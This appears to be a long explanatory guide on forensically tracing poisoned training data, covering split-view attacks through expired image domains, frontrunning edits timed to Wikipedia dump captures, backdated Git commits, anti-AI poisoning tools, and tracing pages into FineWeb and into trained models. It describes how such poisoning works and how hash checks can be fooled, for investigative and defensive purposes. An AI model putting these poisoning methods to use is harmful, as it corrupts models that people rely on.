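The share of innocent mismatches depends on the kind of file. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a dataset of German academic web documents whose users download the text from live addresses. In August 2026, its developers tested 10,000 HTML records and 10,000 PDF records and could still download 36% of the HTML pages and 40% of the PDFs. Of the downloaded PDFs, 56% were identical to the archived file, compared with 38% of the CC-3M images still online. A changed PDF is therefore somewhat more suspicious than a changed image, although the two tests covered different periods.

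Many listed images also never reach a model, for reasons unrelated to hashes. Lee and colleagues could download 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images (77%) in the smallest version of CommonPool. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a similar rate, 76.1%, for a much larger download from DataComp. Only 39.6% of the addresses in that download produced a usable image, mainly because many pictures were too small. So an image's presence on the list is weak evidence that a developer trained on it.

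### Comparing what images look like

A *perceptual hash* summarizes an image's appearance instead of its exact bytes. Software computes it from broad visual features, so a recompressed or slightly resized copy gets the same or a similar value. An investigator could use perceptual hashes to set aside most of the innocent mismatches in a dataset such as CC-3M.

An attacker can exploit this tolerance. Different images can share a perceptual hash, and perceptual hashing, unlike SHA-256, isn't designed to stop someone from deliberately creating a match. Some poisoned images differ from the originals only in ways people can't see, and a perceptual hash may ignore those differences by design. Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would preserve more of a dataset but not meaningfully prevent their attack.

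Investigators can quickly find pictures that have clearly changed by looking for large differences between perceptual hashes, but a small difference doesn't prove that a picture is safe.

Another way to compare images is by *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent what a picture shows. Similar pictures have similar embeddings, and *cosine similarity* measures how close two embeddings are, with a maximum of 1. CommonPool's builders publish embeddings for its images. An embedding can still be available when nobody has kept the original file, but it has the same weakness as a perceptual hash, because an attacker can design an image to produce a similar embedding.

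### Looking for a changed image and a new owner

Since most images change for innocent reasons, the investigator needs a second piece of evidence. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains whose images and owners had both changed since the dataset's release. They got the ownership dates from WHOIS, the public records of domain registrations.

For CC-3M, the researchers had the original images and looked at domains with more than ten of them. They compared images by visual similarity and found one domain with both signs. Its new owner was a squatter, someone who holds domain names in the hope of selling them, and the server returned an advert for every image request.

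Exact hashes flagged two more domains, but neither had changed owners. Their registrations had lapsed briefly, and the sites had re-encoded their images. The combined search left three domains for the researchers to examine by hand, and none showed signs of poisoning.

Researchers compared the embeddings from LAION-400M's original release in November 2021 with those of images downloaded in April and August 2022. They counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity was below 0.99. 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, or about 45% of the dataset. By August, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found no sign of an attack.

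The total grew by only 8 million between April and August, which is surprising if 175 million images had really changed in the months before. Some of the apparent changes may have come from differences in how people downloaded and processed the copies, but checking this would require the original files. The hand check covered only about one in a thousand of the affected domains, so it could easily have missed a small attack.

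Ownership records can also fail to show a change in who controls an image. A private sale may leave the domain's original registration date unchanged. Many image addresses also belong to shared hosting services. Lee and colleagues give the example of Pinterest, which serves images from addresses such as i.pinimg.com. An attacker who took over one customer's account on a shared host could replace that customer's images without changing the domain's registration.

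CommonPool lists the address of each image file but not the page where the image appeared. An investigator can search Common Crawl's WAT files for links to the image to find that page and see what the caption originally described.

### What the surviving records can prove

In this invented example, a model describes photographs of a green snake as garden hoses. Investigators learn that its developer used a list of image addresses, including 40 on one small domain with captions describing garden hoses. The list's builder downloaded and hashed the images in May 2022. A new owner registered the expired domain in February 2024, and the developer downloaded the images in September 2024.

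Investigators can compare the original hashes with what the developer downloaded if the original hashes survive, along with either the developer's raw files or the hashes its software recorded during the download. If all 40 match, the developer received exactly what the builder had hashed. Any snakes in the pictures were therefore already there in May 2022, and the new owner did not cause the problem through these images.

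If the hashes differ and the developer's copies show snakes, the investigators should check what the earlier images showed. A Wayback Machine copy that matches the original hash and shows a hose would prove that the address later returned something different. Together with the change of owner, this would be strong evidence of a split view, but it would not prove intent, since some servers return the same picture for every request. If the hashes differ but the copies still show hoses, recompression is the most likely explanation, although other changes too slight to see are possible.

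Sometimes investigators have only the original hash, because the developer deleted the images or won't share them. They can still check other copies against the hash, including whatever the address returns now. If the current image matches, the developer probably received the same file, unless someone swapped it and later restored it. If it doesn't match, the image has changed since May 2022, but possibly after the developer downloaded it.

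If only the developer's copy exists, investigators can see what the developer downloaded, but not whether the list's builder saw the same picture. Other details in the list may help. If the list gives an image's original size as 800 by 600 pixels, but the developer's record says 640 by 640, the file must have changed. Matching sizes would prove much less, since an attacker could easily give a replacement image the same dimensions.

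Without the original hash or the developer's copy, the investigators still have the address, the caption and the registration date. These show that the new owner could have swapped the images in the seven months before the download. Visiting the address now would show only its current content. An archived copy from September 2024 would be better evidence, but the server may have sent the developer something else. Unless the developer has other records, the investigators can't determine which images it received.

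## Finding which version of a Wikipedia article a snapshot holds

A matching hash confirms only that an investigator has the same copy of a page as everyone else, not whether the page was already bad when the snapshot captured it. Wikipedia offers better evidence because each article has a public history that lists its edits, their times and the accounts that made them. This history lets an investigator find out who added the suspect content, when, and how long it stayed.

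The history is especially useful in suspected cases of frontrunning poisoning, where someone times a short-lived edit to get into a snapshot. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes snapshots called *dumps*, each a downloadable copy of a whole wiki. Dumps are a common source of training text. According to Carlini and colleagues, English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model.

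### From the dump to the edit

A dump normally stores an article's text together with its title and the number, time and editor of the revision. The investigator can work backward from there:

1. Get the dump that the corpus builder used and check it against the published checksums.
2. Find the article, confirm that it contains the suspect content, and note the revision number.
3. Open that revision in the public history and compare it with the one before. The latest editor may only have fixed a comma, in which case the investigator has to go further back to find who added the content.
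4. Look forward in the history for the edit that removed the content.

*A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) gives an example from one article's history. On 31 March 2011 at 22:02 UTC, someone using the anonymity network Tor replaced the opening of a section about a type of vehicle with a misspelled joke about being a dancer. A registered user reverted it 15 minutes later. A dump that captured the article during those 15 minutes would still contain the joke.

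The timestamp stored with an article is that of its last edit, which may be years before the dump. The dump's label also gives only a rough capture time. Wikimedia's *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024), the status page for a small test wiki, lists a completion time of 17:52 on 2 May for a dump labelled 1 May.

Sometimes the dump is faulty. OloffTheMeta (2025), in *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size*, reported that a combined file of English articles had grown to about 75 GiB. Its checksum files were also wrong. A Wikimedia engineer found that the job had run four times, and suspected that each restart had added the articles to the file left by the previous attempt. The smaller files it was assembled from were fine. A corpus built from the combined file could contain some articles more than once, so the investigator needs to know whether the builder downloaded that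 file or the smaller ones.

Corpus builders often discard the revision number, so the investigator has to extract the text from several revisions in the same way and compare each with the corpus text. Some derived datasets make this easier. For example, the rows of Hugging Face's *enwiki articles html 2410* appear to include the last editor's name and the edit time.

A dataset made from finished web pages may contain text that isn't in the article's history. Wikipedia articles can include templates, which are blocks of text stored on separate pages. If someone vandalized a template, the bad text would appear in the article, but the edit would be in the template's history. Administrators can also hide a revision's text from the public or delete a whole page, so an old dump may be the only public copy of the text.

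### When the dump captured the article

A dump captures an article at some time between the last edit it includes and the first edit it lacks. If the article is rarely edited, these edits may be days apart. Carlini and colleagues narrowed the interval by also using edits to neighbouring articles.

In 2022, Wikimedia divided English Wikipedia among several jobs that ran at the same time. Each job went through its share of the articles in order of page number, and the whole process took nearly a day. Within one job, an article with a lower number was therefore always captured before one with a higher number. In this invented example, three articles belong to the same job, and all the times are on the same day:

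| Article, in order of capture | Last edit in the dump | First edit missing from the dump |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier article | 10:52 | 17:30 |
| Suspect article | 08:40 (adds false claim) | 12:10 (removes false claim) |
| Later article | 07:15 | 11:20 |

The suspect article's own history puts its capture between 08:40 and 12:10. The job had not finished with the earlier article until after 10:52, because the dump includes an edit made then. It had already captured the later article by 11:20, because the dump lacks an edit made at that time. The suspect article came between them:

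10:52 < time of capture < 11:20

The false claim had therefore been online for between 132 and 160 minutes when the dump captured it.

With thousands of articles in each job, the intervals become fairly narrow. Carlini and colleagues drew a straight line through each job's intervals to estimate when the job had reached each article. The estimates were on average 27 minutes from the farther end of the interval, so the average error was at most 27 minutes.

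This method can help even when the dump is no longer available. If the corpus still contains neighbouring articles from the same dump job, an investigator can match them to their revisions and estimate whether the job copied the suspect article before or after the bad edit.

### Why newer dumps need a different approach

In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish a new kind of export and to make dumps monthly instead of twice a month. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket on Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, explains that the old full-history and current-page files are now deprecated. Wikimedia still uses the old system to make "pages-articles", a file of current articles, and its downloads page also points to a commercial service that provides articles as finished web pages. Two corpora whose listed source is "Wikipedia, March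 2026" may therefore contain different versions of an article.

The new exports come from a table of page content that Wikimedia updates daily, rather than from jobs that read the wiki in page order, so the 27-minute figure doesn't apply to them. If an export reads the whole table as it stood at one moment, all the articles should have about the same cut-off. An investigator can check this by comparing included and missing edits across many pages.

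An edit from the last day before a full-history export may be missing because of an error in the table behind the export, rather than because it came too late. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review* describes an August 2025 check of that table, which found 4,498 inconsistencies across all wikis for a day with about 1.4 million revisions, or 0.3%. The rate over the table's whole history was 0.04%.

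The new exports have better checksums. The old dumps use MD5 and SHA-1, while Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* describes a file of SHA-256 checksums for each new export.

### How many articles an attacker could have reached

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the dump for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits to test the estimate.

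One study estimated how long bad edits last by searching 18 months of edit summaries for words that usually indicate a reversal. It assumed that each reversal undid the edit immediately before it. About 32% of the reversals came more than an hour after that edit. This method counts reversals of honest edits as well as vandalism, and deliberate attacks might last for more or less time.

The estimate also ignores account bans and limits on how fast people can edit, and uses the timing that worked best in hindsight, which biases it upward. But it assumes only one attempt per article and the least favourable capture time within each interval, which biases it downward.

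Across the 35 other language editions studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these, 22 were easier to poison than the English edition, mainly because smaller wikis had more predictable capture times. Some small wikis have so few edits that the intervals are very wide, and the researchers' cautious method then gives a low figure, so a low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that a wiki was safe.

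### Random order and delayed release

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to make frontrunning harder. One is to capture articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't tell when the dump will reach a particular page. Reversals on English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average. If Wikimedia spread the captures randomly over 24 hours, the researchers' calculation gives this level of protection:

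1 − 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 90% of articles

This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit after volunteers remove it. Random order would also stop investigators from using neighbouring articles to date a capture, unless Wikimedia published the capture times.

The other proposal is to delay each dump and apply any corrections made in the meantime. Only corrections from trusted editors would be applied, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to remove good content. In the study, volunteers made about half of the reversals within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore cut the share of bad edits left in the dump from about 50% to 10%.

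Neither defence would catch a subtle false claim that nobody notices. Such an edit doesn't need careful timing, since it could stay in every dump for years.

Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the study came out, but doesn't appear to have adopted either defence. It introduced the new export system for reliability, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. The move to monthly dumps still halves the number of chances to get an edit into a dump. The new system may also make it harder to predict when an individual article is captured, but "pages-articles" still comes from the old system.

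### Whether the timing was deliberate

It is easy to estimate how often ordinary vandalism ends up in a dump by chance. With one dump a month, the chance that a 15-minute edit will be online when the dump captures the article is:

15 minutes ÷ 43,800 minutes ≈ 1 in 2,900

If vandals made 100,000 edits in a month and each lasted 15 minutes, the dump would capture about 34 of them. All 34 would look well timed, because the dump can include one only if someone made it less than 15 minutes earlier. Being close to the capture time is therefore not separate evidence of intent.

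Repeated attempts are also weak evidence that an editor meant to influence AI training. *VEWS* (2015), a study of how to detect vandals on Wikipedia, found that 27.9% of vandals repeatedly edited a page after others had reverted them, compared with 13.41% of ordinary users. People keep editing after a revert to annoy other editors, promote a product or win an argument, without thinking about AI.

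A pattern across several articles is more convincing. If an account made five short-lived edits in a month, to articles that the dump captured at five different hours, it is very unlikely that all five would end up in the dump by chance. If the account made 3,000 such edits and only one ended up in the dump, chance would be a good explanation. The investigator therefore has to count the edits that missed the dump as well as those that got in.

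This comparison is harder with the new exports. If all the articles have the same cut-off, someone who vandalized 20 pages just before it could get all 20 edits into the export by luck. The same pattern over several months would be stronger evidence.

The investigator can also measure how common these coincidences are. Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* include a monthly edit history that marks reverted revisions. By comparing this history with a dump, the investigator can list every captured edit that was reverted soon afterwards, then check whether the suspect edits differ from the rest. Investigators should save the copy of the history they used, because later page moves, account renames and reversals can change the records of old edits.

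### Dates in code repositories

Code repositories also keep a history of changes, but the dates in it are less trustworthy. Most projects use Git, which stores each set of changes as a *commit*. Git identifies each commit by a hash computed from the project's files, the previous commit's hash, the author's name, the message and the dates. Changing a file in an old commit changes that commit's hash and the hashes of all the commits that follow it.

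A commit's dates come from the author's computer, and the author can set them to anything. A commit made in 2026 can be dated 2019 and still have a valid hash. Wikipedia editors can't backdate their edits this way because Wikimedia's servers record the time.

To date a commit, an investigator needs a record that the commit's author doesn't control. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, records when it visited a repository and which commits it found. If it found the suspect commit on 3 March 2024, the commit existed by then, whatever date its author gave it. If an earlier visit found the same branch without the commit, the author probably published it there between the two visits. The archive can still hold a copy of the commit after the repository's owner rewrites the history to remove it.

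## Following an archived page into a released training corpus

A page may never have reached a model, even if an investigator can show exactly when a crawler captured it. Developers who use Common Crawl usually train on a corpus that has been extracted, filtered and deduplicated, which destroys much of the evidence linking a document to its source. An investigator can still trace a page if the corpus builder published each document's URL and capture date.

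FineWeb, an English corpus that the company Hugging Face builds from Common Crawl, is a good example because its builders publish these details along with their code. Hugging Face lists the steps of its curation pipeline in this order:

1. Remove pages from known malicious and adult sites.
2. Extract the main text from the HTML.
3. Discard pages that a language classifier scores below 0.65 for English.
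4. Apply quality filters.
5. Remove near-copies within each crawl.
6. Replace email addresses and public IP addresses.

### How processing changes the text

The archive's payload digest covers the page's HTML, so it will not match a hash of the extracted text. To confirm that a corpus document came from a particular capture, the investigator has to extract the text from the WARC record again with the same software and compare it with the document.

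Corpus builders use different extractors, so one capture can produce several different texts. FineWeb uses trafilatura, while Olmo 3's training data uses Resiliparse. Many other datasets start from Common Crawl's pre-extracted WET text. Hugging Face considered that text poorly suited to training, so it extracted text from the WARC files for FineWeb instead.

The last step in the FineWeb pipeline can hide evidence because it replaces IP addresses. Suppose a planted page tells AI agents to download a file from a server with a certain IP address. FineWeb's copy of the page will normally show one of six substitute addresses instead, so a search for the attacker's address would find nothing. If a model repeats the original address, it probably learned it from another source. If it produces one of the substitutes, it may have learned it from FineWeb or from another corpus processed with the same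 software.

### What the filters remove

Filtering removes most captures, and the share kept depends heavily on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of anti-AI tools, ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl responses from 2026 through their own reproductions of three pipelines. The FineWeb pipeline kept 8.7%, the C4 pipeline 15.3%, and the DCLM-baseline pipeline 0.2%. A page's absence from one corpus is therefore weak evidence about whether it is in the others.

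Language filtering causes much of the loss, since only about 28% of the sample was in English. Of the pages that passed the language check, the FineWeb pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%. These rates are better starting estimates for an English page.

The 5.5% survival rate that Graf and colleagues found for reader comments is the combined result of three filtering stages. General rules on length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages whose comments had survived text extraction. The language filter kept 40.4% of those pages, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of the pages that passed the language filter.

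A released corpus normally doesn't list rejected pages, so an investigator can't look up why one is missing. For FineWeb, the investigator can run the archived page through the published code and see which filter it fails. This works for the language and quality filters, which examine one page at a time, but not for duplicate removal, which depends on the other pages in the crawl.

A page that passes the filters may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had people check code from the Poison Fountain service and found defects in 66.5% of the samples. They then applied the filters used for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, and 65.2% of the samples that passed were defective.

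### What duplicate removal hides

The FineWeb pipeline finds near-copies with a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and summarizes them with 112 hashes, arranged in 14 groups of eight. If two documents match on all eight hashes in any group, the pipeline treats them as duplicates.

Let *s* be the similarity of two documents, meaning the number of five-word sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both. The chance that MinHash matches them is:

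1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

| Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 90% | More than 99.9% |

A suspect page and a clean one can easily be similar enough for deduplication to treat them as copies. Suppose a mirror of the invented help site has the same router guide without the bad firewall advice, and the two versions are 90% similar. If both are in the same crawl, the pipeline will almost certainly keep only one, which could be either the clean version or the suspect one.

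The opposite problem arises when several addresses serve the same suspect text. Zhang and colleagues found one machine-generated page under 13 addresses in Common Crawl. Once a pipeline has removed all but one copy, a search for any of the other 12 addresses finds nothing, although the text is still in the corpus. A failed address search is therefore worth following with a search for the text.

Hugging Face originally planned to remove duplicates across all of FineWeb, but found that models performed better when it removed them within each crawl separately. This also helps investigators, because a page kept from several crawls appears several times with different capture dates.

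### Fields that lead back to the capture

Each FineWeb document comes with five fields that an investigator can use to find the original capture. The values below belong to a sample document on the dataset card, a recipe for peanut butter and jam crème brûlée:

| Field | Sample value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| url | A page on allrecipes.co.uk, with tracking codes | Finding the page in the URL index |
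| date | 2021-10-15T21:20:12Z | Identifying the capture |
| dump | CC-MAIN-2021-43 | Choosing which crawl to search |
| file_path | CC-MAIN-20211015192439-20211015222439-00600.warc.gz (folder path left out) | Finding the WARC file |
| id | urn:uuid:e5a3e79a-13d4-4147-a26e-167536fcac5d | Confirming that it is the right record |

The URL index lists the record's position in the WARC file and its payload digest, which FineWeb omits. The investigator looks up the address in the index for CC-MAIN-2021-43, picks the capture with the same time as the FineWeb entry, and downloads the record. If the identifier in the record's header matches FineWeb's id field, it is the right capture.

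These fields are especially useful if Common Crawl hides a publisher's pages from its search tools. The investigator can download the WARC file named in the corpus and search it for the identifier without using the index.

In Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value, the sample documents from an early 2013 crawl have no capture date. They include the file path and identifier, so an investigator can still find the date in the original record.

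Other builders publish less about each document. One small community corpus on Hugging Face gives each document's address and crawl name but no capture time, file path or record identifier. This is enough to find the capture if the crawler fetched the address only once in that crawl. If the crawler fetched it twice and the page changed in between, the investigator has to compare the corpus text with both versions. If a corpus also omits the addresses, the investigator has only the text to work from.

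Researchers can also use addresses and dates to study the corpus as a whole. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled 25,000 addresses from each FineWeb-Edu release since 2015. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that were blocking Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. The older captures may be the only ones Common Crawl ever has of these pages.

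### Which version of the corpus to search

A document can be in one version of a corpus and missing from the next. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a later copy of the dataset card, lists five versions:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 21 April 2024 | First release |
| 1.1.0 | 31 May 2024 | Reprocessed 11 crawls after a fault in duplicate removal; added one crawl |
| 1.2.0 | 3 January 2025 | Added eight crawls |
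| 1.3.0 | 31 January 2025 | Added documents that the pipeline had missed in nine crawls; removed certain domains after a legal notice |
| 1.4.0 | 11 July 2025 | Added six crawls |

Version 1.3.0 of FineWeb added about 400 billion tokens, and the crawl from February and March 2024 grew from 157 billion tokens to 213 billion. Someone searching today's FineWeb might therefore find a document that was not in the copy a developer downloaded in 2024. They could also fail to find a page that was in the developer's copy, if it came from one of the domains removed since.

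Older versions of FineWeb are still available, so the investigator should search the one that was current when the developer downloaded the corpus. A developer who downloaded it on January 1, 2025, for example, would have received version 1.1.0. The investigator may not be able to follow individual edits within a version, because Hugging Face has merged the edit history of version 1.4.0 into a single entry.

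### Output from anti-AI tools in Common Crawl and FineWeb

The study by Zhang and colleagues is the clearest example so far of tracing suspect content from a website into a released corpus. The researchers arrived at the eight sources mentioned earlier by collecting 173 candidates from Reddit posts and removing news links, code-hosting sites and other irrelevant addresses.

Three of the eight had tool output in the January to June 2026 crawls, and the other five had none, for the reasons described earlier.

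| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 | 14 |
| Maze of pages generated by Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| Home-made crawler trap on a blogger's site | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

Poison Fountain generated new text for every request, so all 14 captures were different. The blogger's trap served a small set of pages under many addresses, which is why its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. The tools' developers ran all three sources, so the figures do not show how much output reached Common Crawl from other websites that installed the tools.

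None of the 704 captures could be in FineWeb, because version 1.4.0 ends with the June 2025 crawl. The researchers found one maze page in FineWeb, from an earlier group of 53 that Common Crawl captured in four crawls during 2025. They searched only two of those crawls, which held 36 of those 53 pages and supplied more than 443 million FineWeb documents.

The researchers used the timestamp to match the page to its capture. The page consisted of plausible phrases joined into nonsense, such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population".

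Finding one page was about what the researchers should have expected. When they ran the archived maze pages from 2026 through their reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived. Applied to the 36 pages from 2025, that rate gives:

36 × 0.03 = 1.08

This is a useful check, but one surviving page is too little evidence to confirm a 3% survival rate. If each of the 36 pages independently had a 3% chance of surviving, there was a 33% chance (0.97³⁶) that FineWeb would contain none of them. If the true rate were only 1%, there would still be about a 25% chance of finding exactly one.

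The researchers didn't search the other two crawls, which held the remaining 17 maze pages. At a 3% survival rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of those pages is in FineWeb too.

### Why searching for distinctive phrases failed

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find Poison Fountain's output by its wording. From their collected responses, they extracted possible fingerprints, including function and software package names, short stretches of code, names of people and organizations, and claims about software versions. They then checked how often each fingerprint recurred and whether it also appeared in ordinary text and code.

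The errors were distinctive, but none appeared in more than one response. For example, an invented baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros, appeared in only one.

The features that did recur were not useful either, because they also appear in many unrelated documents. They were real function names, licence notices and other ordinary material that the tool had copied from its sources.

The researchers then tried to detect invented names automatically. They built a list of names from half of a large collection of real code and tested it on the other half. The test flagged 61.5% of the real names as invented because they weren't on the list.

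Crawl records worked because they don't depend on what a page contains. If an address is known to serve tool output, every capture from it is worth checking, whatever its wording. But an investigator has to know the address first, so this method would miss captures from undisclosed sites.

Phrase searches are more promising when the suspect content should have much the same wording wherever it appears, like the bad firewall advice on the invented help site or the error "vegetative electron microscopy".

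### Comparing one crawl with another

Crawl names can also show when a source entered a corpus, which can be hard to tell from the total. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) examined the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb, in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* That part holds 26.5 million documents from 96 Common Crawl snapshots dating from 2013 to 2024.

An AI agent with tools for counting, sampling and searching documents was asked to look for systematic faults, without being told what those might be. In all three runs, each costing less than $3, it found the same content farm, which had 1.4 million machine-generated pages across 2,851 sites on free hosting services.

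A Slovak speaker then labelled sample pages without knowing where they came from. The speaker judged 14 of the 19 sample pages from the farm to be junk or not proper Slovak, compared with 2 of 25 pages chosen at random. This check was important because the labels did not support another of the agent's seven findings.

The farm accounted for 5.3% of all the documents, but they were unevenly spread across crawls. It was nearly absent before 2022, grew quickly late that year and reached 38.7% of the documents from the crawl labelled 2023-06. Someone who sampled only the earlier crawls would probably have missed it.

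The pattern can also help test whether a source caused a problem. If a model trained only on crawls from before 2022 shows the same odd behaviour as a newer one, the farm is unlikely to be the cause. If only the newer model shows it, the farm could be the cause, but so could anything else that changed.

A sudden rise may partly reflect which pages Common Crawl fetched that month. FineWeb2 is also deduplicated across all crawls, so the number of documents from each crawl depends on which copies the pipeline kept. The dataset includes the number of near-copies each document had, but not their addresses.

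Published metadata can contain mistakes too. Šuppa and colleagues tested a simple rule that FineWeb2's language scores should have followed and found violations in 11 of 12 parts of the dataset.

### Searching a corpus by its text

Scanning trillions of words for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index first. Early tools included ROOTS Search and GAIA Search, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes others that covered two older corpora, C4 and the Pile, but didn't scale to the largest modern corpora.

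Infini-gram, released in 2024, made exact searches practical at that scale with a *suffix array*. This is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. The idea is easier to see with the letters of one word. From each position in "banana", the remaining letters are, in alphabetical order:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

All the places where "an" occurs are now next to each other. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, as people do with a paper dictionary. This takes about 41 steps in a corpus of 1.4 trillion words, and doubling the corpus adds only one more.

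The main drawback is the size of the index. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes an infini-gram index of Olmo 3's pretraining data that took up 52 terabytes and required 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that compresses the text and index together to 44% of the original text's size. It covers the Pile, DCLM-baseline and, most usefully for investigators, the text of three whole Common Crawl releases from January to March 2025. Anyone can search these through a website. Within those releases, an investigator could look for a passage that a curation pipeline later removed, or find other addresses with the same text. The documents' metadata is also searchable.

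An exact search fails if a single character differs. To get around this, researchers can split the passage into overlapping pieces and count how many appear in the corpus. Xu and colleagues did this with 50-character pieces to check whether test questions for AI models had leaked onto the web. They treated a question as "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared and "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% did. This method could find a lightly edited copy of the firewall advice, although common phrases would produce some false matches.

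*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that also finds passages with changed, added or missing words. The tool represents each word by numbers that reflect its meaning, and builds possible variations of the query one word at a time. After each word, it discards variations that don't occur in the corpus, which keeps their number manageable. On FineWeb-Edu's 1.4 trillion words, 95% of searches finished within 0.28 seconds. The public demonstration covers a corpus of about 100 billion words.

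The extra flexibility also produces looser matches. For example, the tool gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62, although they mean different things. Investigators would need to read each result before treating it as a copy of the suspect content.

### Starting from the model's answer

An investigator who has a strange answer from a model but no suspect page can work back from the answer to the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with all the training data of the Allen Institute's open models. The largest model it supported at launch had 3.2 billion training documents.

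The tool uses infini-gram to find every stretch of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical 450-token answer. For most web documents, the user can also see the original address and use it to trace the page back to Common Crawl.

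If more than ten documents contain a phrase, the tool picks ten at random, so it may not show the suspect page. Exact matching also works badly for code, because a model can rename things without changing what the code does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed names and found that it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method for passages longer than 15 tokens.

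Even a perfect match doesn't show where the model learned something. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer. Many pages may contain the same phrase, and the model may have produced it by combining things it learned from other pages.

These tools also work only for models whose training data is available to search, which excludes most models. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a different approach: a developer trains the model to name the dataset behind each answer. The developer has to set this up before training, and an investigator who learned the dataset's name would still have to find the page within it.

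### From the corpus to the model

A document can be in a developer's corpus without the model ever having trained on it. Developers usually combine several sources and decide what share of the training text should come from each. These shares are called *mixture weights*. If a source has *S* tokens and supplies a share *w* of a training run of *T* tokens, the average number of times the model reads each document from that source is:

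w × T ÷ S

Suppose the firewall advice is in a source with 500 billion tokens, and that source supplies 10% of a 2-trillion-token training run. Each document in the source is then used an average of 0.1 × 2,000 ÷ 500 = 0.4 times. If the run draws documents at random and doesn't repeat any, there is a 40% chance that the advice was used in training.

For a few open models, the published figures are detailed enough to calculate the average number of passes over the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* describes Comma v0.1-2T, which was trained for 2 trillion tokens on a dataset of 463.6 billion, an average of about 4.3 passes. Another team then trained that model on 30 billion more tokens. Two-thirds of these, about 20 billion, came from a Danish collection of 6.83 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 2.9 passes, although tokens may be defined slightly differently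 in the two counts.

These are averages, and a developer may repeat some parts of a dataset more often than others. But when the average is well above one, the model was probably trained on any given document at least once.

Other developers disclose only part of what the calculation requires. According to *Dolma* (2024), StableLM 2's developers disclosed that the model was trained for two passes over 2 trillion tokens, but not what the data contained. An investigator would know that the model was probably trained on each document twice, but not which documents were used.

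The strongest record is the *data order*, which lists the documents used at each step of a model's training. It can settle whether a document was used before training ended. Developers may not have to store the whole list. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of ways to track training data, mentions software that processes data in a repeatable way. Someone with the same data, settings and software could rerun the process and recover the original order.

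EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released tools to reconstruct the exact order of the training data for its 2023 Pythia models, and copies of each model saved throughout training. An investigator could find the step at which a Pythia model was trained on a suspect document, then test the saved copies from just before and just after it for the behaviour in question. If the earlier copy already shows the behaviour, that exposure to the document did not cause it. If only the later copy shows it, the document is still one of many that the model was trained on between the two copies.

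Developers of closed models generally don't publish their mixture weights, number of passes or data order, so outsiders can't run these checks on those models.

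## What dataset cards, provenance audits and legal disclosures can date

If a developer keeps its corpus private, an investigator may have to rely on descriptions of the data. Some come from dataset builders and others from outside researchers, and the European Union and California now require AI developers to publish their own. Almost all of these documents describe whole datasets or websites. Their dates can rule out a source, but they can't show what a page contained when a crawler fetched it.

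### Dataset cards

A *dataset card* is a document that describes a dataset's sources, dates, processing and licence. The idea owes much to *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. It lists questions for dataset builders to answer about why and how they made the dataset, what it contains and who maintains it. In 2022, Google researchers introduced Data Cards, structured summaries for readers with different levels of expertise. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file that appears on the dataset's page, with tags at the top for details such as language and licence.

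An investigator can use a card in several ways:

- The sources show which crawl, website or earlier dataset to search next.
- The collection period can rule out content that appeared later.
- The version number helps to work out which copy a developer downloaded.
- The processing steps show whether the builder's software might have removed or changed the suspect content.

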